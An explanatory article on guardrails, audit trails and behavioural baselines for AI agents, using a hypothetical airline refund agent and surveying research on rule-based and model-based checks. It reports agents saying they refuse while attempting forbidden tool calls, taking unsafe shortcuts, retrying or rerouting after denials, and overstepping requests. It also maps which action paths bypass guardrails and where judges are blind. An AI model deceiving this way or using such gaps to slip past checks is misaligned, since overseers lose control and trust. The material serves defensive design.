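# Oversight and guardrails for deployed AI agents: design, audit trails and behavioural baselines

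## What are guardrails, audit trails and behavioural baselines?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that look up a record, send a message, run code or move money. Companies use agents in customer support, healthcare and software development, where a mistake changes a real account or file. A deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work, uses guardrails, audit trails and behavioural baselines to limit such mistakes. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's model that can allow, block, alter or escalate an input, an output or an action. An audit trail is a preserved record from which someone can later reconstruct the agent's actions and the checks on them. A behavioural baseline is a description of the agent's normal behaviour that the deployer compares with its later behaviour.

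### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through a harness, the software that passes it context and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a function, with the function's name and arguments. At each step, the model either calls a tool or replies to the user, and the tool's output is added to the context the model reads before its next step (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*). A run is one execution of a task from start to finish, and a trace is the ordered record of its steps. The harness can be very simple. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, built their test agents from off-the-shelf models and a list of tool descriptions, with no memory or planning module.

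In a hypothetical example, an airline's customer-service agent has four tools. The tool authenticate_user confirms a customer's identity, get_booking fetches a reservation, cancel_ticket cancels it and issue_refund sends money back. The airline does not allow refunds for flights already flown. A customer asks for a refund on a flight she has already taken. The model calls authenticate_user, and the harness runs it and returns a confirmation. The model then calls get_booking, and the result includes the fare and the status "flown". The model does not account for the status and proposes issue_refund with the booking number and the amount. The harness executes the call, which sends the refund, and the model writes the customer a polite message.

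Researchers have seen much the same mistake in simulation. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes an airline policy under which the agent may cancel only trips that the customer has not begun. The policy includes the warning "The API does not check these for the agent", where the API is the interface the agent uses to reach the booking system. In a successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), Hong and colleagues observed that an agent can cancel a flight already flown, which they attributed to the rule being written in the model's prompt and not enforced by code. Moving from GPT-4o to the stronger GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Newer models may do better still, but for an airline with thousands of refunds a week, even a low rate means a steady number of wrong payments. Hong and colleagues argue that risk-averse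 companies need to know whether they can rule an action out altogether.

### Why filtering text is not enough

A text filter examines the words that pass between user and model. In the refund case, the customer's request is polite and the reply is friendly. The harm is in the function call, which consists of a function name, a booking number and a sum of money, so a filter for threats or slurs doesn't detect it.

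An agent can also refuse a request in words while attempting it through a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models mock tools in regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, then asked for things that each field's rules forbade. They counted the runs in which the model attempted the forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final message. In one, the model wrote that it must follow data protection protocols while it called tools to query clinical data and export a document. All six models produced such cases, and 219 occurred under a system prompt that told the model to verify authorisation before every call. That is a small number in a study of 17,420 runs, but these cases show that a refusal in the chat window does not prove that the model attempted no forbidden action.

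Gupta and colleagues put matched requests to five open-weight models, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. The 10% figure makes Command R look safer than it is, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Training may narrow the gap between chat refusals and tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which training models on written refusals sometimes carried over to their tool calls, though two of the models then stopped calling tools for harmless requests as well.

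These experiments use openly harmful requests, many of them phrased to wear down a refusal, whereas the airline's usual problem is that the model overlooks a field while serving an honest customer. In both cases, a check has to read the tool call itself. How much effort that check deserves depends on the agent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* names three factors: the stakes of an action, how easily someone can undo it, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. It lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions.

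### One wrongful refund

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes runtime guardrails as monitors that inspect an action the model has proposed, before the harness executes it, and block, rewrite or escalate it. A guardrail's enforcement point is the place in the system where it intercepts actions, and its policy is the set of stated requirements it enforces. The airline's guardrail could be a few lines of code that look up the booking and reject the refund if the customer has flown. That would be a rule-based guardrail (some papers say "symbolic"), which uses program code to compute its verdict from explicit conditions. A model-based guardrail, which some papers call "neural", gets its verdict from a trained classifier or a language model.

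The conversation can continue after a block. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that sits between an agent and its tools, returns each denial to the agent so that it can correct itself. The airline's agent could then explain the rule to the customer or transfer her to a member of staff. Cartagena and Teixeira found that enforcement reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but that the models attempted forbidden calls at about the same rate with or without it, so a blocked refund is still worth recording.

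Now suppose the airline had no such guardrail and its accountants find the payment two months later. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says that an investigator then needs to know what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. A log of tool names alone shows only that issue_refund ran, which the accountants already know. To judge the payment against the rule, the investigator needs the flight status that get_booking returned, the arguments of the refund call, and any staff approval. If no source preserved the flight's status, the investigator cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule, even if the log contains many other events. With a full record, the airline can attempt failure attribution, which means finding the step or component that caused a failed run. The model may have overlooked the status, or the booking system may have returned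 an old one.

A single refund reveals little about whether the agent has changed, so the airline needs a baseline drawn from many runs. Suppose that in a normal month 4 runs in 100 end in a refund, nearly all for flights not yet flown. If the share rises gradually to 7 in 100 over the summer, the agent may be showing drift, a gradual change in behaviour away from the baseline. The rise could also be due to storms that made the airline cancel more flights. A departure from the baseline gives staff a reason to open the traces, but it does not prove that any one refund was wrong. It can also reveal a kind of error that nobody had thought to write a rule for.

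### Training, testing and performance monitoring

Developers also train models to behave well, and the more often that works, the less a guardrail has to catch. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rails that training embeds in a model from rails that a developer programs around it, and recommends using both. Users cannot easily change the embedded rails once the model is running, and an airline that rents its model from another company may be unable to retrain it when a fare rule changes. Training also leaves no record of what the model does. Nian and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned model, one that always acts as its makers intend, cannot be audited if the system around it logs too little.

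Testing before release shows how the agent handles the cases the testers chose. The airline might try a hundred invented bookings with the status "flown" and see the agent refuse every refund. If the booking system later starts marking such flights "used", the test result no longer describes the live service. Testing and oversight can overlap, however. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) lists guardrails and an "agent evaluator" as separate building blocks, but developers can run the evaluator both at design time and on a live agent.

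Ordinary performance monitoring covers speed, cost and error rates. The wrongful refund was a success by those measures because the tool responded quickly and returned no error, and the customer was happy. Nian and colleagues similarly criticise dashboards that record prompts and tool names but omit approvals and the caller's identity. Such dashboards help engineers keep a service running but can leave compliance questions unanswered.

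### From text filters to checks on actions

The first widely known guardrails for language models dealt with conversation. NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA researchers described in October 2023, works as a proxy between the user and the model. Developers write dialogue rules in a small language called Colang. Additional checks screen each user message before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the user. In a test by Rebedea and colleagues, GPT-3.5 blocked 93% of harmful prompts without these checks and close to 99% with both, though with both it also blocked 2% of helpful prompts.

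Two months later, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a guard model from Meta. The team trained it on three quarters of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses and kept the rest for evaluation. The model labels a message "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the category of risk, such as violence or criminal planning. A deployer can substitute other categories by changing the model's instructions. But the model is designed to classify messages in a conversation, and none of its six original categories covers a refund for a flight already taken.

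The idea of guarding actions also came early. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a reference design for agents, places guardrails at the user's input, the model's output, document retrieval, tool use and the steps in between. The design also includes an audit trail, which it calls a "black box recorder", that keeps the inputs and outputs of every component, including the guardrails.

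Working systems followed in 2025 and 2026, and *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes several. AgentSpec lets developers write a rule as a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call by a fixed procedure. FORGE policies can depend on earlier events in a run and apply across several agents. *AIRGuard* (2026) likewise describes a move from filtering prompts to controlling tool calls as they happen.

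Other researchers built guard models that judge whole runs instead of single messages. *AgentDoG* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reads a complete trace and judges whether the agent behaved unsafely at any point, because a harmless final reply can follow a harmful action. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) applies the method to live agents and argues that some risks build up over several steps that would each pass a check on their own. However, if the guard model reads the trace just before the final reply, the refund may already have gone out. *StepGuard* (2026) also reports that a version of AgentDoG judged whole runs better than the general model it was built on, but individual steps worse.

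The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes text filters as one layer in a stack that also limits each tool's permissions, tests actions in a sandbox and has people approve irreversible steps. It adds that stricter policies reduce severe risks but may block unusual cases that are harmless.

### Coverage, evolvability and accountability

A deployer choosing among these designs must also decide how widely each guardrail should apply. The airline's refund check is a use-case-specific guardrail, written for one agent's task, tools and rules. A unified guardrail is one guard model, policy or platform that serves many different agents. Composable guardrails are separate guardrails that a deployer can add, remove and combine.

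Coverage is the share of an agent's actions, or of the ways it can act, that reaches a check. It depends on the enforcement point, which "determines which operations are visible and which effects can be blocked" (*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). If the airline's cancel_ticket also returned the fare automatically, a guardrail on issue_refund alone would miss every refund made that way.

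Evolvability is how easily the deployer can change its oversight when models, tools, rules or threats change. Accountability is the ability to determine whether the agent followed a policy and who is responsible if it did not. Lu and colleagues note that an agent's owner, the provider of its model and the providers of its tools may share responsibility, so it may not rest with the airline alone.

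These aims can conflict. Each check the airline adds for coverage may need revising when a tool or fare rule changes, so a thoroughly guarded agent can be slow to update. Quick updates can make accountability harder, because an investigator must first establish which version of the rule applied on the day of the refund. The widest coverage may come from a guard model that can assess almost any action, but nobody can trace its verdicts to a written rule.

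## How does a guardrail decide whether an action may go ahead?

The airline's agent has proposed issue_refund for a flight that the customer has already taken, and the harness holds the call until a guardrail decides whether to allow it. A rule-based guardrail decides by running code, while a model-based one passes the call and some of the surrounding conversation to a trained model. Both can fail if they aren't given the fact that settles the case.

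### Checking a precondition

A precondition is something that must be true before an action may run, such as the airline's refund rule. The guardrail takes the booking number from the proposed call, looks up the booking itself and checks its status against the rule. It does not use the model's reasoning or the customer's account of her trip, so the same booking always gets the same decision.

The guardrail needs its own lookup because the model may have misread the earlier one, or may be relying on a result that has since changed. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an architecture in which the model can only propose an action, and separate software compares the proposal with the true state of the system before anything runs. In a prototype for cloud infrastructure, written policies blocked 93% of the unsafe proposals. A second check, of whether each action fit the justification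 the model gave for it, rejected the other 7%. He and Yu built both the prototype and the benchmark, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on other systems. The more informative result is the median added delay of 12.4 milliseconds, which is too short for an airline customer to notice.

A precondition also depends on whether the data field it checks is up to date. If ground staff update a flight's status three hours after landing, the guardrail will approve refunds for that flight during those three hours.

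### Writing the rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule names a trigger, which is the event that activates it, then one or more predicates, which are true-or-false tests, and finally an enforcement action. Their worked example is a money transfer: if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user to confirm. The airline could adapt it with few changes:

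```
rule @stop_flown_refund
trigger issue_refund
check flight_already_flown
enforce stop
end
```

The predicates describe the forbidden situation. The agent violates the rule when every predicate p(u, τ) is true, where u is the user's request and τ is the run so far. The rule is easy to read, but flight_already_flown is a function that a programmer has to write to look up the booking. An auditor who wants to know what the rule does has to read that function too.

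AgentSpec has four enforcement actions. "Stop" ends the run, and "user inspection" lets a person decide whether to proceed. "Self-examination" shows the model the rule it was about to break and has it plan a different step. The fourth runs an action the developer chose in advance, so the airline could open a case with its complaints team instead of issuing the refund.

In tests with a coding agent, Wang and colleagues report that their rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. The rules also flagged some harmless programs, and the researchers let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run after inspecting them. With a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so these results show what the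 rule language can express, but not how well a rule works against a risk that nobody foresaw. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a sample of cases caught 87% of risky code in cases outside that sample, which is probably closer to what a deployer should expect.

### Rules about order and about where data came from

Some conditions depend on earlier steps. The airline wants authenticate_user to succeed before any refund, for the same customer and in the same run. To check this, a guardrail can't just examine one call at a time. It has to keep some memory of the run, called state, such as a flag that it sets when authentication succeeds. An earlier action can also rule out a later one. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of banning network access after an agent has read a sensitive file, even though each action may be harmless alone.

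Information-flow tracking attaches a label to data and keeps it attached as the data moves. Suppose the airline labels the card on the original booking "trusted" and a card number typed into the chat "untrusted", and allows refunds only to a trusted card. If the agent copies the typed number into a note on the booking and reads it back later, the number is still labelled "untrusted" and the guardrail blocks the refund. Labels can also protect secrets, for example by keeping one passenger's passport number out of a message to another.

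Sistla and colleagues class AgentSpec as stateless, meaning that it assesses each action in isolation. That seems a little harsh, because AgentSpec passes the run so far to each predicate, and a programmer could write a predicate that searches it for a successful authentication. But AgentSpec has no labels that follow data as it moves.

### What Tether adds and what it proves

Tether is a policy engine for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The text of a command may reveal little about what it will do, since one short line can start a script that opens any file. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into eleven types of action, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent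 and sends the network requests; otherwise it discards both.

In the researchers' example, a company's inventory file is labelled "Sensitive". The agent uploads a harmless status report, which the policy allows. It then copies the inventory over the report. The policy allows this too, because the data stays on the machine, but the report's label changes to "Sensitive". When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether denies it.

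Tether's labels, from least to most restrictive, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Combining two labels, written ⊔, gives the more restrictive one. If T is the label on the model's context and σ(r) is the label on the contents of file r, reading r changes T to T ⊔ σ(r). In the published version, nothing lowers T again, so after an agent reads a Sensitive file, its context stays labelled Sensitive or higher until the run ends.

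Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy of 24 rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the policy. One is that if a run starts with no Secret data in the model's context, no sequence of allowed actions can bring any in. They proved this by induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that each allowed action preserves it. Testing can't establish this because it covers only the sequences somebody tried. They also proved that adding a permissive rule never overrides an existing denial, which would reassure an airline that adds rules every season.

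The proofs cover the abstract actions, but they do not show that Tether translates real commands into the right ones. The researchers tested that translation and repaired the gaps they found. The airline has an easier problem because each of its four tools takes named arguments and has a known effect, but someone would still have to describe correctly what each tool does.

On two benchmarks of software tasks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Some of those false alarms came from searches that opened every file on the machine, including secret ones the agent wasn't looking for. The scope excludes runs that use databases or background programs, and harm from the content of what the agent writes, such as bad code in a file it is allowed to edit. The researchers refined the policy on benchmark traces, so a new workplace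 would probably see more false alarms at first.

### What a model-based guardrail reads

A condition that needs interpretation is hard to check with code. The airline might allow a refund for a flight the customer has already taken if there was "a serious failure of service", and somebody or something has to read the complaint to decide whether a broken seat counts.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to give each input a score, such as 0.7 for "wrong refund". A language-model judge is a general model that gives a verdict based on a prompt containing the policy, the user's request and the proposed action. A developer can change a judge's policy by editing the prompt, but usually has to train a classifier further on new examples.

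What a guardrail model reads can matter as much as which model it is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that reviews the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action, and it removes tool outputs because they may contain instructions planted by an outsider. Anthropic accepts the drawback that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job number in a lookup or made it up.

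In the refund example, a judge that can't see tool outputs would miss the decisive fact that the booking is marked "flown", because the agent gets that from get_booking. The judge would see only a polite request and a well-formed call. The airline would have to look up the booking's status separately, as the precondition check does, and give it to the judge.

### From a score to a verdict

A developer sets a threshold score above which the guardrail blocks an action. If the classifier gives the refund a score of 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 blocks it and a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. Lowering the threshold lets fewer wrong refunds through (misses) but stops more proper ones (false alarms).

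Suppose the agent proposes 2,000 refunds a week and 40 of them are wrong. At the low threshold, the guardrail stops 90% of the wrong refunds and 5% of the proper ones. It misses 4 wrong refunds and stops 98 proper ones, so almost three quarters of the refunds it blocks are owed to customers. At the high threshold, it stops 70% of the wrong refunds and 1% of the proper ones, so it misses 12 wrong refunds and stops about 20 proper ones. The right threshold depends on how much a wrong refund costs the airline compared with an angry customer, which no measure of accuracy captures.

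A judge that answers only yes or no has no score to adjust, but its instructions can make it more or less strict. Anthropic runs its judge in two stages. The first-stage prompt tells the model to err on the side of blocking and to answer immediately. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before it answers. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. However, it raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the judge had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words as permission for more than the user had agreed to. For example, a judge might treat an airline customer's "please sort out my booking" as permission to cancel the booking.

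Another option is to send uncertain cases to a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a language model that sorts tools into categories such as spending and deletion, so that a user can forbid a whole category. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring its low-confidence answers to the user cut the failures to 11% but raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. The gain was small because the model was confident in most of its mistakes. When Yan had it classify ten difficult tools ten times each, it also gave five of them inconsistent action labels.

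Determined attackers can defeat many learned detectors.

A judge can apply rules inconsistently even when they are written in its prompt, so adding them does not make it a rule-based guardrail. When Sistla and colleagues ran Anthropic's judge on the benchmark runs with its default instructions, it caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and raised false alarms on 9.7% of the harmless ones. Adding their policy to the prompt cut false alarms to 3.5%, but the judge caught slightly fewer harmful runs (89.2%), partly because it applied the list of approved network addresses inconsistently. The comparison favours Tether because they chose runs that Tether could handle. Still, code seems the better choice where a condition can be written as code, as it can for the flown flight.

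### How errors accumulate over a run

A low false-alarm rate per action can add up to a high chance of a false alarm over a long task. If a guardrail wrongly flags a share p of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 4% for a refund that takes four tool calls and about 26% for a task that takes 30.

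The same formula may explain why Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms when it added a second stage. With 30 checked actions per run, cutting the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% per action would reduce the share of runs with at least one false alarm from about 93% to about 11%.

Errors within a run are rarely independent. A judge that misreads an unusual fare is likely to misread it every time it comes up, so a few runs may collect many false alarms while most have none. The 26% is therefore a rough guide, and the true share of interrupted runs could be well below it. When an action is irreversible, even a single miss does harm, because one wrongly approved refund is enough to lose the money.

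### Why OSGuard's best guardrail changed so little

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing, first on single actions and then on whole tasks. For the first test, human annotators labelled each of 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The guardrail was a language model that received the user's instruction, a screenshot, a text description of the screen and the proposed action. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose the right label 79.9% of the time.

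The second test used 45 tasks in which the instructions were harmless but the environment could lead the agent into an unsafe action. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also holds history from other sites. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries, or it can take the shortcut of deleting everything, which completes the request but is unsafe because it also erases the other history. The researchers built the tasks from ordinary ones that the agent could already complete, so a failure was unlikely to reflect a lack of basic skill.

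| | No guardrail | Best guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% (28 runs) | 62.2% (28 runs) |
| Completed unsafely | 37.8% (17 runs) | 33.3% (15 runs) |
| Ended after repeated blocks | – | 4.4% (2 runs) |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another before it did harm. It also stopped one run that had been safe without it. With so few runs, the small fall in unsafe completions could be due to chance.

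The mix of actions in the first test partly explains this. The same model made no mistakes on actions from ordinary tasks, where the correct label was always "allowed". On actions from tasks with traps, no model scored above 0.48 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances misses and false alarms across the three labels. The best model's score over all 324 actions was 0.80. Only 58 of those actions came from tasks with traps, so the overall accuracy mostly reflects easier cases.

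Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards which mislead agents are also hard for guardrails to recognise. Clicking "delete all" looks like progress towards a cleared history, and a model has to notice the other sites' entries to see the problem. The airline's refund also fits the request, and the reason to refuse it is in one field of the booking. A second model looking at the same screen may overlook that field too, but a line of code that fetches the status will not.

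A guardrail's accuracy on one set of actions may not carry over to another, either. DeAction, a guardrail from a different research group, was 84% accurate on its makers' own benchmark but only 58% accurate on OSGuard's single actions, where it recognised about a fifth of the unsafe ones. Deployers should therefore test a guardrail on their own agent's actions, including some that look right but are wrong.

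### After the verdict

When a guardrail rejects an action, the simplest response is to block it and end the run. This is safe but wastes the run if the rejection was a mistake, so many systems give the agent the reason and let it try again. In OSGuard, agents had two more attempts at each step before the run ended. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if no user is present.

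These limits matter because each retry gives the guardrail another chance to miss a harmful action. If it misses 17% of harmful actions and the agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts resemble each other, so the real chance is probably lower, but it still rises with every retry.

The agent may also look for another way to reach the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that this is often useful but feels like overreach when the person objected to the purpose rather than to a particular permission. If the airline's denial mentions only issue_refund, the agent might try cancel_ticket next. A better denial would state that the customer must not get money back for this flight by any route.

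Sometimes a guardrail can't justify either allowing or blocking an action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for judging AI advice in industrial plants, counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as correct answers when evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. If the booking system returns two different statuses for the same flight, the airline's guardrail could hold the refund until a member of staff has reviewed the case.

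A guardrail can itself fail, because a lookup times out or the judge's service goes offline. It then either lets the action proceed (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). The airline would want the check on issue_refund to fail closed, since losing money on a wrong refund is worse than getting a complaint about a late one. A check on the tone of a reply could fail open. Yan's prototype instead asks the user whenever the classifier fails, returns an invalid answer or has low confidence. Developers must also decide whether to allow or block actions that no rule mentions. If the policy allows them by default, the agent can use a new tool freely until somebody writes a rule for it.

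### Where real-time checks matter most

Checking every action with equal care takes money and attention. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly tuned monitoring may overwhelm people or miss failures. A deployer can use its three factors of stakes, reversibility and freedom to decide where to concentrate. An agent has wide freedom if, for example, it chooses and chains its own tools or keeps a memory between sessions. The organisation also recommends layering checks before an action, during it and across steps, because no single control catches everything.

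The airline's agent has only four fixed tools, so its range of actions is narrow. Refunded money is hard to recover, which justifies a strict check on every issue_refund call. A booking lookup changes nothing, but it exposes personal data, which Partnership on AI counts as high stakes. The guardrail should therefore at least confirm that the customer has proved her identity.

Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. The agent can skip the judge when it reads files or edits files inside the user's project, where the user can review and undo the changes. Commands to the operating system and requests to outside services go to the judge unless a narrower rule already allows them.

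### How often people simply approve

Escalating an action to a person works only if that person reviews it. Most of the 15 systems with approval prompts in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) request approval for individual commands or calls, which can mean hundreds of prompts in a working day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such prompts. That figure alone is little evidence that users approve without looking, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

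Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it makes the classifier. The testers also had nothing to lose in the test environment, so a developer guarding a live database might check more carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

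Yan found more resistance among 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of the excessive ones. A second group, for whom a model handled the routine actions, let through 46%. A third group could settle decisions in advance by writing standing rules, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because people in that group saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and far fewer let it announce the trip in public.

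Fatigue and poor information both seem to weaken user review. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

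To address both problems, the airline can let code settle the clear cases, so that staff see only a few refunds a day, and show staff the flight date, the status "flown", the amount and the rule in question. A function call with only a booking number would give them almost no information.

Asking people to approve a whole plan would reduce the number of prompts further, and people seem to examine plans more closely. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, against 3% of individual permission requests, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. For the refund, approval would come too early, because a plan to authenticate the customer, look up her booking and refund the fare seems reasonable until the lookup shows that she has already flown.

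## Which of an agent's actions can a guardrail check?

The airline's check on issue_refund covers only the refunds that pass through it. The ideal, called complete mediation, is that every access to a protected resource must pass a check. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances, and recommended a "reference monitor". The monitor checks each attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program against what the program's user is allowed to do. It must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to test thoroughly.

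An agent guardrail can be open to tampering, too large to test fully, or missing from some of the agent's actions. If an airline keeps its refund rule in a file that its agent can edit, the rule is not tamper-proof. A language-model judge is far too large to test exhaustively, although the code that holds each call until the judge answers may be only a few lines long. It is also hard to confirm that a guardrail runs on every attempted action, because somebody has to know every way the agent can act.

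Even a guardrail's own developer can misjudge which actions it checks. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks agents' tool calls in the kernel, the core part of an operating system that opens files, starts programs and makes network connections for all other software. The developer first claimed that all 123 paths from the agent to the system went through a check, but withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, only 43 of which were checked.

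### How guardscope counts paths

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, built a framework for testing such claims. They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can lead to an effect:

- The harness can run a tool inside its own process. The tool either changes nothing outside the harness's memory or works directly on files and connections.
- It can start another program, which either finishes within the tool call or keeps running afterwards.
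- Agent code can connect to an outside service directly or through a helper on the same machine.
- The harness can call a tool server, a separate program that offers tools, over the web or by either of two local routes. A tool can also call a tool server itself.
- The agent can delegate work to another agent or leave a job with a scheduler.
- Some effects involve no ordinary tool call. The harness may act on the model's text directly, send a tool server some other kind of message, or receive a request from one.

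When the harness starts a program through a tool call, a guardrail's check on that call covers what the program does until the call ends. If the program keeps running after that, its later actions involve no new tool call, so nothing triggers another check.

Toyoda and colleagues class an action as "checked" if its route crosses the guardrail's enforcement point. An action is "bypassed" if it takes effect without crossing one, and "prevented" if something outside the policy blocks the route, such as a network filter that refuses all direct connections. A checked action can still be misjudged, for example when a guardrail approves a wrong refund.

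### What each position can check

The researchers compared eight arrangements, from no guardrail to one in the kernel, and worked out from each design which paths it would check. Several use a gateway, a server between the harness and its tool servers that inspects the calls passing through it.

| Position of the guardrail | Paths checked, of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing |
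| Gateway to remote tool servers | 1 | Content of each request |
| Same gateway, direct network connections blocked | 1 (1 more prevented) | Content of each request |
| Gateway to all tool servers, direct network connections blocked | 3 (1 more prevented) | Content of each request |
| Harness's own permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session context |
| Harness's permissions plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
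| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

The counts leave out paths that depend on how a developer sets up the system. For example, a gateway also checks a call from one tool to another tool's server if the developer routes that call through it. A guardrail in the kernel misses tools whose effects stay in the harness's memory, and it catches a scheduled job only if it monitors the event that runs the job.

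An agent's actions can take five paths that bypass every guardrail position outside the kernel: direct operations by a tool inside the harness, helpers on the same machine, scheduled jobs, programs that keep running after their tool call ends, and requests from tool servers. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining positions outside the kernel gives a guardrail more information but no more coverage. This is true for those five paths but seems too strong as a general rule. In their table, a gateway alone may check two other paths, but those paths are marked as bypassed when the gateway is combined with the harness's permissions. It is hard to see why adding permissions would remove the gateway's check.

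A guardrail in the kernel covers a wide range of actions but gets little information about what each one means. Suppose issue_refund sends a request to a payment company. A gateway receives the function name, the booking number and the amount, so it can look up the booking and apply the refund rule. A guardrail in the kernel can observe only that a process connected to the payment company's address. It can't link the connection to a tool call or tell a proper refund from a wrong one. It also picks up activity from programs unrelated to the agent, and the deployer has to install it on the machine where the agent runs.

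Toyoda and colleagues also classified existing products under their scheme, mostly using documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and the researchers found only one tool, ActPlane, that enforces agent policies in the kernel.

A guardrail that checks one path of 15 may check far more or far less than a fifteenth of an agent's actions. If the airline's four tools are all on one remote tool server and the agent has no other way to act, the simplest gateway checks everything the agent does. The same gateway might check almost nothing for a coding agent that constantly starts programs. A deployer should therefore list the paths its own agent can use and remove the ones it doesn't need, which may be easier than guarding them.

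### What happened in the test runs

Toyoda and colleagues then ran each arrangement with real software. They replayed the same 15 actions through a working harness without a language model, so every run was identical. Before each run, they tried an action that the policy had to deny, and continued only when the guardrail blocked it. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded which actions took effect, and they compared that record with the guardrail's log. They counted a denial only if the sensor's record showed that the action had not happened.

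The simplest gateway checked only calls to remote tool servers, as expected from the table. Blocking direct connections prevented two of the network actions. Together, the harness's permissions and Microsoft's gateway checked all seven tool calls in the test. No policy check covered the other eight actions, which were making network connections, starting programs, writing files and reading credentials.

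ActPlane, which runs in the kernel, checked seven of the 15 actions and denied one of them, an attempt to start a program. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message. These results are nearly the opposite of those for the permissions and gateway, so the two arrangements together might have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not test them together.

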